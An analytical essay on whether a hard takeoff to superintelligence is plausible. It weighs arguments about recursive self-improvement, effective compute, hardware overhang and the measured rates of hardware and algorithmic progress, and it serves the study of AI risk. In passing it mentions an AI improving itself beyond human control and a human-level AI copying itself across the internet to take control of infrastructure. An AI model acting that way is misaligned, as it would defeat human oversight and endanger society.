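# Is a hard takeoff to superintelligence plausible? Hardware progress, software progress and the speed of self-improvement

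## What is a hard takeoff, and how is it supposed to happen?

A takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A hard takeoff lasts days to months, too short for society to respond while it happens. A soft takeoff lasts years or longer. Both end in superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will pass certain milestones, defines superintelligence as AI "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks".

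The distinction matters because a soft takeoff would give people more time to respond. Scott Alexander explains this in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), which recounts a long argument between two AI researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a hard takeoff, while Paul Christiano thinks a soft one is more likely but gives a fast one about a one-in-three chance. In a soft takeoff, AI visibly transforms the world before the situation becomes desperate, so researchers can test weaker systems and governments can act. In a hard takeoff, the methods for keeping AI under control must already exist and work the first time, and whoever owns the first superintelligent system decides much of what follows.

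Writers use different labels and thresholds for takeoff, and Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects a dozen rival definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* lists his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). A hard takeoff therefore includes all of Bostrom's fast category and the quicker part of the moderate one. Bostrom's endpoint is also well beyond outperforming the best individual experts. Barnett quotes it as intelligence "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal".

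### Hardware, software and effective compute

Compute is the amount of computation available or used, usually counted in arithmetic operations. Hardware progress means better chips, which deliver more compute per dollar. Software progress means AI developers get better results from the same compute, through better algorithms, data, training methods or code.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, combines hardware and software in a single quantity, effective compute, which is physical compute times the efficiency of the software that runs on it. A laboratory that doubles its stock of chips and makes its software twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. A laboratory can get more physical compute because the price of computation falls, which is hardware progress, or because it spends more, which is not. Spending can grow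 only until the money runs out. Davidson therefore splits the effective compute of the largest training run (the computation that produces a new AI model) into three factors: software efficiency, computation per dollar, and dollars spent.

Davidson states that effective compute rests on an assumption that every improvement in algorithms simply reduces the compute needed to reach a given ability, so the methods of 2020 could have reached the same ability with enough compute. If superintelligence depends on an idea that older methods could not replace with any amount of compute, effective compute will not predict it.

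### The feedback loop

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician and statistician I. J. Good gave the classic account of how a takeoff might start. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and declined to guess what principles its successors would devise.

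People usually call this loop recursive self-improvement, but they use the term for quite different things. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in a 2026 note that some people mean any feedback from AI to building better AI, others mean only feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others mean AI research with no humans involved. The first and weakest sense is convenient because it leaves the strength of the effect to be measured.

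Good's paragraph doesn't specify how strong the feedback is or how long the process would take. Suppose the first machine works alone and needs a year to design a successor twice as capable. Suppose also that a machine twice as capable does the same work in half the time. If every doubling is equally hard, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and the whole endless series fits into two years. If each doubling is twice as hard as the one before, every round takes a year and capability grows exponentially at a steady rate. If each is four times as hard, the rounds take one year, then two, then four, so each doubling takes longer than the last even though every machine is a better designer than its maker.

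*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point against Good with a formal model. The explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs short of something it needs, such as computing power or data. The paper distinguishes a self-sustaining acceleration from an intelligence explosion. In a self-sustaining acceleration, AI alone is enough to speed up AI progress, without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training chips. In an intelligence explosion, taken literally, capability goes to infinity in finite time, like the series of rounds that fits into two years. Real machines would hit some limit first, but an acceleration could greatly increase their capability before then.

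Good wrote about designing machines without distinguishing between their hardware and their software, but the distinction matters a great deal for speed. A better chip has to be manufactured before anyone can use it, whereas a better program can run immediately on existing chips. If software improvements alone made AI progress accelerate on a roughly fixed stock of hardware, the result would be a software intelligence explosion, which is the most direct route to a hard takeoff.

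### Fast, sudden and concentrated

Writers on takeoff often conflate three questions: how quickly capability rises, whether it jumps or rises smoothly, and whether one project gets far ahead of the others.

A takeoff can be fast without a sudden jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses "discontinuous" only for a sudden step, either in capability or in its rate of growth, and points out that progress along a smooth curve can be extremely fast if its growth rate keeps rising. The rounds that took twelve months, six months and three months follow such a curve, with more progress in the last month than in the whole first year. A jump needs some further cause, and *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives two candidates. One is a missing component, without which an almost complete AI is of little use. The other is a hardware overhang, in which far more chips already exist than a new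 AI program needs, so its owners can immediately run many copies of it or speed it up.

A takeoff can be fast without being concentrated in a single project. In 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Yudkowsky on their shared blog about how concentrated it would be. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) republished the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* ("foom" is slang for a hard takeoff). Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself beyond the world's ability to control it. Hanson expected AI to spread through the economy as electricity did, with no project far ahead of the others. Hanson was the gradualist of the two, but by Barnett's account he also thought that machine intelligence could make the world economy double within months.

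Smooth growth and a single winner can also occur together. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a table on Issa Rice's wiki, lists the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as expecting no discontinuity but still expecting one project to get massively ahead, perhaps by converting a small lead into a large one. The table defines a discontinuity as one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than everyone else combined, which mixes a claim about the shape of growth with a claim about how concentrated AI capability is.

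### How to measure the speed

Calendar time is the obvious measure of takeoff speed, but it depends heavily on where the clock starts. Davidson started it when AI could readily automate 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the economy (weighted by their value in 2020) and stopped it when AI could automate all of them. His median estimate was three years, with a one-in-ten chance of less than about four months and the same chance of more than twenty years. He guessed that going from AI that matches human professionals at nearly everything to superintelligence would then take less than a year. This forecast is soft if you count the whole transformation, but it could be called hard if you start at human level, as Bostrom did.

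The AI Futures Project measures takeoff between a narrower pair of milestones, from the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the project estimates that this would take 1.5 years if laboratories go at full speed, with no regulation and their usual allocation of compute. This is too slow to count as a hard takeoff, but many laws take longer to pass.

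A different approach compares progress with its own past. Katja Grace of AI Impacts measures a jump by the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same improvement. If some measure of performance has doubled every year and then rises 32-fold in one year, five years of progress have arrived in one. The figure is easy to compare across technologies, but it depends on the choice of yardstick. Alexander gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, it earns a paper in a minor journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. On the IQ scale each year brought exactly one year's progress, and on any scale that people cared about at the time there was an enormous jump. (An IQ of 5 means little, but the arithmetic makes the point.)

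Under an economic test Christiano proposed in 2018, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so even a slow takeoff would bring faster growth than any in modern economic history. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because somebody nearly always builds a somewhat worse version of a powerful technology first, and a somewhat worse version of very powerful AI would already speed up economic growth. In Alexander's account, Yudkowsky replies that regulation could keep useful AI off the market for years, so that AI barely affects output until it is too late to matter.

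*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example of a takeoff that is slow by Christiano's test. In the example, AI can do any work a human can, and its output triples every year. Human output grows 3 percent a year and is 100 in the year when AI output matches it. Four years earlier, AI produced about 1 and humans about 89, so total output has more than doubled, from 90 to 200. A year later AI produces 300 and the total passes 400, which is the first one-year doubling. The takeoff counts as slow because the four-year doubling came first. Growth in the five years is roughly 6, 11, 24, 53 and 100 percent, and in the second year most people could still see AI as a modest industry. Grace's measure shows no jump in AI output, because it triples every year throughout.

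If the test is applied to other time spans, the world economy has already had a "fast" takeoff that lasted a thousand years. AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for periods in which the economy doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled in four times as many. It found one fairly clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a likely earlier one around the beginning of agriculture, which lasted six thousand years. Both count as fast because of the ratio between successive doubling times, though the records for both are thin.

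Economic output can also lag far behind AI capability, so any economic test would detect a takeoff late. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, separate what AI can do from whether anyone has deployed it and from whether society has changed as a result. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and whose median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The wording of the questions explains part of this 69-year gap, but the gap is too large for wording to explain all of it. An AI could go from human level to superintelligence inside a laboratory in two months while world output kept growing at its usual few percent a year. That would be a hard takeoff in calendar time, but Christiano's test would not yet detect it.

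The word “slow” is misleading. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024) argues that a takeoff that begins gradually, with weak AI speeding things up early on, may reach superintelligence sooner than one that begins late and abruptly. The discussion there also distinguishes calendar speed from speed relative to humans, since people who use AI systems and learn from them may keep up for a while with machines that are improving very quickly. The calendar time from human level to superintelligence is still the most useful single measure for judging whether society can respond in time, because legislatures and safety researchers also work by the calendar.

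### The argument from hardware

Since 2008, the debate has moved from analogies towards quantitative models. Forecasters such as Davidson and the AI Futures Project simulate the path from one milestone to the next, while economists such as Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback loop. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but was getting stronger. An older, simpler argument, if it holds, would rule out a hard takeoff without any such model.

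Hanson set out the first half of this argument in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* (2013). Computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, and algorithms seemed to have improved at a comparable rate, within a factor of two. Hanson thought this coincidence needed explaining. One possible explanation was that there are always decent ideas for better algorithms, but researchers need better hardware to explore them. This roughly fitted what he had heard about how people design algorithms. If that is right, he wrote, there is "less prospect for self-improving algorithms making huge gains".

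The second half of the argument is about manufacturing: the lead time between deciding to expand hardware and running the new machines can be years for advanced chips and the factories that make them. An AI that designed a better chip in an afternoon would still have to wait for someone to build it. According to the full argument, software has improved about as fast as hardware because better software depends on better hardware. Since hardware takes years to produce, it follows that AI cannot go from human level to superintelligence in days or months, however good it becomes at designing its successors.

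The argument depends mainly on the claim that software progress depends on hardware progress. The two could have kept pace for unrelated reasons, in which case a slow supply of new chips would not limit what an AI could gain by rewriting the software for existing chips.

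## What are the reasons to expect a sudden jump, and how strong are they?

The best-known argument for a hard takeoff does not require better chips. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) expected an AI to become more capable mainly by rewriting its own software and by buying, renting or stealing time on existing computers. He argued that new chip factories take so long to produce benefits that an AI would turn to them only after exhausting every quicker option.

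He was much less definite about how long the climb to superintelligence would take. He wrote that it might take months or years, or days or seconds.

### Reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky calls the strength of Good's feedback loop the return on cognitive reinvestment. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in 1942. Each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons, and k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose this slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, and without them k would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the same return per round can produce growth more than a thousand times faster if the rounds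 are short enough.

Yudkowsky uses the reactor to distinguish three possibilities, not as evidence about AI. If each gain in ability takes exponentially more work than the last, self-improvement fizzles. For example, if the gain is the natural logarithm of the work put in, 1,000 units of work yield about 6.908 units. Reinvesting them raises the gain to only 6.915, and later rounds add almost nothing. If returns are slightly above break-even, AI grows steadily, as the world economy has done for many decades. If returns are far above break-even and the rounds are short, the result is a hard takeoff.

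Yudkowsky expects high returns because people have never been able to reinvest in their own brains. Farming, science and computers made humanity far more productive, but nobody could use those gains to get faster neurons or a larger cortex. During his 2008 debate with Hanson, a commenter objected that the loop was already closed, because chip engineers already used computers to design chips. Yudkowsky (2008) answered in *Sustained Strong Recursion* with a thought experiment in which engineers at the chip maker Intel could use only computers from 1998, or were given computers from 2018 in sealed boxes so that they could not copy the design. He guessed that neither change would matter much. Computing power was doubling about every 18 months, and a doubling might take 19 months with the old machines and 17 with the new ones.

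He then supposed that the engineers were themselves programs running on the chips they designed. With human engineers, computer speed grows exponentially with time, or s = e^t in suitable units. Yudkowsky assumed that speed depends on y, the amount of time the engineers have spent working, so s = e^y. For humans, y grows at the same rate as calendar time, but engineers who run on their own chips work at the speed of those chips, so dy/dt = e^y. The solution, y = −ln(C − t), goes to infinity at the finite date C. Like the shrinking rounds of Good's machines, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes 18 months, the whole series takes 36 months.

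If these engineers had chips from six doublings in the future, their progress by the calendar would be 64 times faster. Even a stall in chip progress lasting ten years of working time would hardly matter, because engineers running a thousand times faster than people would get through it in under four days.

Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic", partly because its engineers think faster but never become smarter, and he considered becoming smarter the more important change. The scenario also assumes that robots and instruments speed up along with the engineers. If they don't, he wrote, their speed determines the rate of progress instead. This is a serious gap for chips, because slow factory machinery would hold up even the fastest designers. The scenario fits software better, though AI researchers still need computing time for experiments.

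The guess about Intel is also open to doubt. Another commenter replied that engineers could not design or simulate modern chips on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old machines and pay somewhat more, but he admitted that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. If the commenter was right, computers were already an important part of the loop in 2008, and the loop had produced only the familiar steady doubling.

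These objections don't refute the warning that a past trend may not continue once the conditions behind it change. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who pointed out in 1976 that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment had shifted once the US Federal Reserve tried to exploit it. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, likewise describes what human engineers achieved at human speed. Yudkowsky asks whether minds that could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds would still need 18 months to produce the next generation of hardware. It would be odd to insist that they would. The critique is a reason to distrust the old growth rate, but it doesn't provide a new one, and Yudkowsky conceded that his own model made only vague, qualitative predictions.

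### Many small innovations

Hanson thought this was far too speculative. He wrote in 2008 that it is "way too easy" to invent new mechanisms and theories, so people should test them on familiar cases before applying them to remote ones. He preferred to look at perhaps four earlier jumps in the rate of growth: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Based on these, he expected another transition to take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to month. Yudkowsky objected that everybody who reasons this way picks a different set of precedents, and that four cases can't support such a precise forecast. The second objection seems fair, although even Hanson's forecast is not conservative.

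Hanson's more concrete objection was that most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. In the opening posts of the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate, he imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, decades before most people used any of them. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Because tools need so many small insights, Hanson doubted that a look at modern software would have saved it.

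Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Engelbart's tools made his engineers somewhat more productive, but not enough to build much better tools, and Engelbart "wasn't running on his own chips". This is a reasonable answer to the example, which shows only that good office software doesn't start a takeoff, but it doesn't answer Hanson's point about the thousands of small insights. An AI developer might get those insights by running thousands of copies of its system, which would then be a large community of builders in one company. Hanson's point would then count against a takeoff by a single program, but much less against a fast takeoff. Copies cannot replace users so easily, because some flaws in a tool appear only when people try to do real work with it, and that takes time.

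Brian Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, extended Hanson's case. Tomasik had long leaned towards Yudkowsky's view, but changed his mind in 2014 after a friend pointed out how much computing power a human-level mind would need. He noted that nearly all past AI innovations had come in tiny steps, and he expected even a secret government project to add abilities a little at a time. He quoted Hanson, who in nine years as an AI researcher had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. In Tomasik's experience, data mattered more than the learning algorithm. Gains from data also need hardware to process it, and hardware generally grows steadily.

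Two of Tomasik's other arguments have held up less well. One, again from Hanson, was that a small project would have to become much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning at once. General-purpose language models have weakened this argument, since a single model can now write software, translate and do mathematics, and an improvement in training often helps with all three. The other came from the writer J. Storrs Hall, who argued that an AI improving itself into a world power would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, and would do better to specialise and trade. That is a good reason to doubt that an AI could make everything it needs, but an AI that worked only on improving AI software would be competing with AI researchers, a far smaller group.

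Tomasik did not rule out a hard takeoff. He also thought an AI with only human-level ability might take control of human infrastructure by copying itself across the internet, so a soft takeoff would not guarantee safety.

A more general doubt applies to every version of the reinvestment argument. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) points out that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast and persistent enough to dominate the world. Expecting this one to do so requires a specific reason, such as a measurement of its strength. The page also observes that the loop would speed up progress without strictly producing a jump, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before.

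### Humans and chimpanzees

People who expect a sudden jump infer from human evolution that a modest change to an AI near human level might vastly increase its power. Humans have reached the Moon, far beyond anything chimpanzees can do, even though the two lineages separated only a few million years ago. Human brains are about four times as large, but they look much like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, with a larger prefrontal cortex and presumably many small changes in the wiring.

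Yudkowsky makes a more careful argument from the same history. Evolution is slow and wasteful. A mutation that raises fitness by 3 percent has about a 6 percent chance of spreading through a population, and in a population of half a million, spreading takes about 875 generations. Even so, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each improvement in intelligence had been much harder than the last, the later step should have taken far longer. Yudkowsky admits that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger, which would hide some of the increasing difficulty, but he doubts it could hide much.

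Yudkowsky's second piece of evidence is the size of the human brain, which uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If thinking harder had brought little further benefit, better wiring should have let the brain shrink and do the same work with less energy. The brain grew instead, so better wiring must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. Yudkowsky concludes that large gains in intelligence don't always require exponentially more hardware. This counts against the fizzle, but it is little help in judging whether a program could go from human level to superintelligence in a month, because human evolution took hundreds of thousands of generations.

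In a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano replies that chimpanzees' survival does not depend on science, technology or the accumulation of culture, so evolution selected only weakly for these abilities. It may have missed simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at them. Even in humans, the benefit of passing on knowledge goes largely to the group, while selection acts mostly on individuals. An ability can therefore improve suddenly once selection happens to favor it. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful all along. If an easy change would make a system much more useful, somebody will probably try it early, so usefulness should rise fairly smoothly.

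This is the best answer to the comparison, but it works only if simple changes were available to chimpanzees and AI developers keep finding the equivalent changes to their own systems. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives the first condition a probability of roughly 50 percent and the second roughly 30 percent. The second figure is low because scientists often overlook things. For years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a critique of early neural networks, the field dismissed the method that now underlies nearly all of AI. Modern developers also choose a training objective and let an automatic process adjust the network, rather than designing it in detail. If the objective doesn't reward an important ability, they may miss it, much as evolution did.

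An ability can also become useful suddenly even when the skill behind it improves gradually. Suppose each generation of animals copies a skill correctly 90 percent of the time. The skill will last about ten generations on average. At 95 percent it will last about twenty, which leaves much more time for one of the animals to improve it before it disappears. With perfect copying, it would never disappear. Small gains in memory or attention could have tipped early humans into cumulative culture this way, and something similar could happen to AI systems that learn to build reliably on their own earlier work.

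The human advantage may also come from language and large numbers. AI Impacts suggests that humans may owe much of their success to sharing innovations across a group, and less to individual intelligence than it seems. If so, part of the leap was a one-time gain, and an AI that learns from human writing starts with much of it. Yudkowsky replies that people may be only just over the threshold for sharing skills. They pass them on slowly and badly, while an AI could copy a skill exactly to thousands of others. Nobody knows how much such copying would add, but a single evolutionary episode with at least three possible explanations is weak evidence for a jump in AI.

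Even if Christiano's reply is completely right, it rules out only a sudden jump, because the continuous takeoff he describes would still be very fast. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* holds that the doubts about his reply justify only a small shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

### Hardware overhang

Of the three arguments, only the last depends mainly on hardware. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) started from a popular forecast that cheap computers would match the human brain within a few decades, and that the software for human-level AI would follow within another two decades. Critics usually attacked the second step, because people could have a powerful computer without knowing how to make it intelligent. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if the critics were right and the software took much longer.

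Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) argues that once a human-level program exists, its owners can get more out of it by giving it more hardware. How quickly they can do this depends on what had delayed the program's creation.

If hardware is the last obstacle to human-level AI, the first such system will need nearly the largest computer any project can afford. There will be few spare machines to run copies of it, and growth will at first be limited to the pace at which hardware improves. If software is the last obstacle, hardware will keep getting cheaper while researchers search for the missing ideas. By the time they find these ideas, their computers will be far more powerful than the program needs, which is called a hardware overhang.

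Suppose a human-level program needs a computer that costs a billion dollars, so a project with a billion dollars can run one copy. If researchers take 20 years longer to find the program, and the price of computation halves every two years, the price will have halved ten times. The same program will then need less than a million dollars' worth of hardware, and the project can run about a thousand copies on the first day.

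The argument implies that people who are optimistic about software should expect AI to arrive early and take off gently, while pessimists should expect it to arrive late and take off sharply. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth takeoff. He considered a late, sharp takeoff more dangerous than an early, gentle one because it would follow decades of disappointment and catch most societies unprepared.

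He also gave some evidence that software was the harder part. Hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He thought this was because important ideas have to come one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't match a thousand people working for ten, because each new experiment depends on the results of the last.

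The first human-level program will have predecessors, which weakens this argument. A slightly worse program, finished slightly earlier, could have used the same surplus of hardware. AI Impacts compares this to the release of a new audio player. Its makers can copy it onto millions of machines overnight, but nothing dramatic happens, because those machines already had an audio player that was nearly as good. In the same way, a thousand copies of a new AI would replace a thousand copies of one that was almost as capable, so copying can enlarge an existing jump in capability but can't cause one.

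The reply holds if the software improves gradually, but not if the program hardly works without one particular idea, because a predecessor that lacked the idea could not have made good use of the hardware. So the overhang argument also needs a reason to expect the last step in software to be big. One possible reason is that intelligence is simple, so researchers might find the essential method all at once. AI Impacts is unconvinced, because people have invented many simple things and sudden leaps in performance are still rare. It had verified only about five cases in which a single advance was worth more than ten years of earlier progress. It also allows that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, may already be the simple method. Further progress would then come mostly from adding hardware, which usually happens gradually.

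Today's AI is much closer to the hardware-limited case. Leading developers train their best models on close to the largest collections of chips they can get, because more computing power has reliably given better results. AI Impacts argued that this was to be expected, since if extra hardware brings large gains, it would be surprising for developers to leave them unused until human-level AI arrived. By Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning, an AI developed through current research should therefore have little spare hardware to expand onto, and its takeoff should start gradually.

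Even so, two kinds of overhang could remain. One arises because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Suppose a developer trains a model on a cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second, and one copy of the finished model needs 10^15. When the training ends, the same cluster can run 100,000 copies. If the model can do AI research, the developer gets a very large research staff without buying more chips, though the copies will have to share those chips with their experiments. The previous model could also run in large numbers, so by AI Impacts' reasoning this isn't a jump unless the new model is much better. But the developer doesn't have to hire or train the new researchers, which removes one delay that would otherwise slow the takeoff.

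The other kind would come from software. Shulman and Sandberg assume that a human-level program needs a fixed amount of hardware, but better algorithms reduce that amount. If someone found a way to get the same ability from a hundredth of the computing power, every data centre built for the old method would suddenly be a hundred times larger than necessary. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* suggests that such ideas may now have larger effects than they used to. When programmers wrote their knowledge of a task into the software by hand, a good idea could substitute for computing power. Researchers now look mainly for ideas that make better use of computing power, so the same idea may have a larger effect if it arrives when more hardware is available. This kind of overhang could occur even in an industry that uses every chip it can buy, but it requires a very large gain in efficiency within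 a short time.

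## Have hardware and software historically improved at similar rates?

Better software has sometimes sped up a task as much as a computer thousands of times faster would have. Hanson's argument assumes that, over the decades, software has improved at about the same rate as hardware. To test this, researchers need to measure both in the same unit, and their results depend heavily on how they do it.

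### Converting a software gain into a hardware gain

The simplest way to compare software progress with hardware progress is to run an old program and a new one on the same machine. If the old program takes 100 minutes and the new one takes one minute, the new software gives the same speedup as a computer 100 times faster. Chess programs all get the same amount of time and differ in how well they play, so researchers instead estimate how much faster a computer the old program would need to play as well as the new one.

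The answer depends on the problem, including its size. Suppose an old program sorts a list of n items in n² steps, and a new one needs n log n steps (with logarithms to base 2). For 1,000 items, the old program takes a million steps and the new one about 10,000, the same speedup as running the old program on a computer 100 times faster. For a million items, the old program takes a trillion steps and the new one about 20 million, which matches a computer 50,000 times faster. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, switching programs equals about 13 years of hardware progress for the shorter list and 31 years for the longer one.

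People also give bigger problems to faster computers, so a test on today's problems tends to favour today's software. Christiano's *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) therefore separates software that is simply better from software that is better suited to big machines. He proposed two matches between an old chess program and a new one. In the first, the new program's computing power is reduced until it only just beats the old program on the old machine. In the second, the old program's computing power is increased until it can compete with the new program on the new machine. In his hypothetical example, the new program needs only 1 percent of the old machine's computing power, and the old program needs 10,000 times the new machine's. The software gain would then be 100-fold by the first match and 10,000-fold by the second, and the usual estimates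 would fall between the two.

Hardware and software progress both compound, so the fairest way to compare them is to count doublings. Hanson's millionfold fall in the price of hardware is about 20 doublings. Software that improved at half that rate would have doubled ten times and become a thousand times better, while software that improved at twice the rate would have become a trillion times better. Both rates would count as similar to the hardware rate because they are "within a factor of two" of it.

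### Grace's six domains

Most of the evidence for similar rates goes back to *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Grace gathered existing records on logic problems, games, factoring, physics simulation, operations research (the mathematics of planning and scheduling) and machine learning. She concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. She also found that improvements were mostly incremental and fairly smooth on the scale of years. She called the paper "a collection of first glances".

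In chess, the best programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. (Elo is a rating scale on which a player with a 100-point lead should score about 64 percent.) Hardware seemed to account for about half of this, but the estimates were noisy. Chess forums put the gain from doubling a processor's speed at about 60 points, while one change of test machines suggested 30 or fewer. An older estimate of hardware's contribution was so high that it left no room for any software progress between 1978 and 1989, which Grace thought implausible. She could not measure the software gain directly in such cases, so she subtracted a guess about hardware from the total, and any error in the guess also affected the software figure.

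Go programs had improved by about one stone (the unit of handicap in Go) a year for three decades. Each doubling of computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, and fewer at higher levels, which again was consistent with hardware providing about half of the progress. Progress was less smooth over shorter periods. In one series of matches against strong young players, the handicap the best program needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and in another stretch it didn't change for three years.

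For physics, Grace relied on a 2004 report that argued for more spending on large simulations. In its chart of fusion simulations, software and hardware had contributed about equally. The report also credited algorithms with making simulations of simple models of magnetic materials ten million times faster between 1970 and 1995, while hardware became only a thousand times faster. Grace warned that the report's examples were probably chosen because they showed a lot of progress.

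Grace's data on satisfiability solvers are cleaner. These programs check whether any combination of true and false values makes a long logical formula true, which is useful for tasks such as testing chip designs. Regular competitions run many solvers on nearly the same hardware, so the gains come almost purely from software. Grace's summary gives an improvement of 5 to 15 percent a year, but her detailed tables, which cover 2007 to 2011, show running time falling by 12 to 29 percent a year, depending on the type of problem. At those rates, running time takes between two and more than five years to halve. Progress looks much faster in a collection of past successes that one researcher chose to illustrate fast progress. One problem in it took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, about 16,000 times less, although it is unclear what hardware he used.

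The other domains add little to the headline figure. Grace could not tell how much of the progress in factoring came from hardware, and most of her machine learning data measured accuracy, which doesn't convert easily into speed. Some optimisation programs had doubled in speed every year, faster than hardware. "Fifty to one hundred percent" is a reasonable summary of a few rough estimates, though software improved faster than that in some cases and slower in others. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats the figure "with low confidence".

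### Eighty-two years to one minute

In *Designing a Digital Future*, its 2010 report to the White House, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology claimed that better algorithms had brought far larger gains than faster processors in many areas. Its example came from the optimisation expert Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

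Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, describes what appears to be the test behind these numbers. The problem was a linear program, which means finding the best plan when all costs and limits are simple sums. It had 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. Three versions of the commercial program CPLEX solved it on the same 2002-era type of processor. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours, and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds. The 82 years was presumably calculated from the 1988 version's time, since 29.8 days on a computer a thousand times slower comes to almost exactly that.

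The 43,000 is therefore a real measurement, but of one problem. Grace thought Grötschel had very likely chosen that problem because its speed-up was large. In a wider study of linear programs published in 2002, Bixby found that algorithms had contributed a factor of about 1,000 over a similar period, the same as hardware. Algorithms sped up the production-planning problem roughly 40 times as much. Bixby also reported little progress in linear programming algorithms after 2004.

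Even in the council's example, the gap between hardware and software looks smaller when measured in doublings. Hardware doubled about ten times in the 15 years and software about 15 times, so software progressed one and a half times as fast.

### Optimisation after 2001

Koch, Berthold and colleagues ran a much broader test in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022). They compared the best commercial solvers of about 2001 with the best of 2020, using the fastest solver from each period for each problem. To measure hardware separately, they ran code that had hardly changed in 20 years on an old Pentium III and on a modern desktop processor. The modern processor was about 20 times faster. On the same modern machine, the new solvers were about nine times faster than the old ones on linear programs and about 50 times faster on mixed-integer programs, in which some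 quantities, such as the number of trucks, must be whole numbers.

These averages include only problems that the old solvers could finish in a day. On one standard set of 240 mixed-integer problems, the old solvers failed on 149 even on a modern computer, and the new ones typically solved those in under two minutes. Koch and colleagues showed that assigning each failure a running time, such as a full day, can produce almost any average speed-up. The average gain on the set was 37-fold with a one-hour limit, 335-fold with a 24-hour limit, and 8,125-fold with a heavy penalty for each failure. They preferred to report the 50-fold gain and the newly solvable problems separately.

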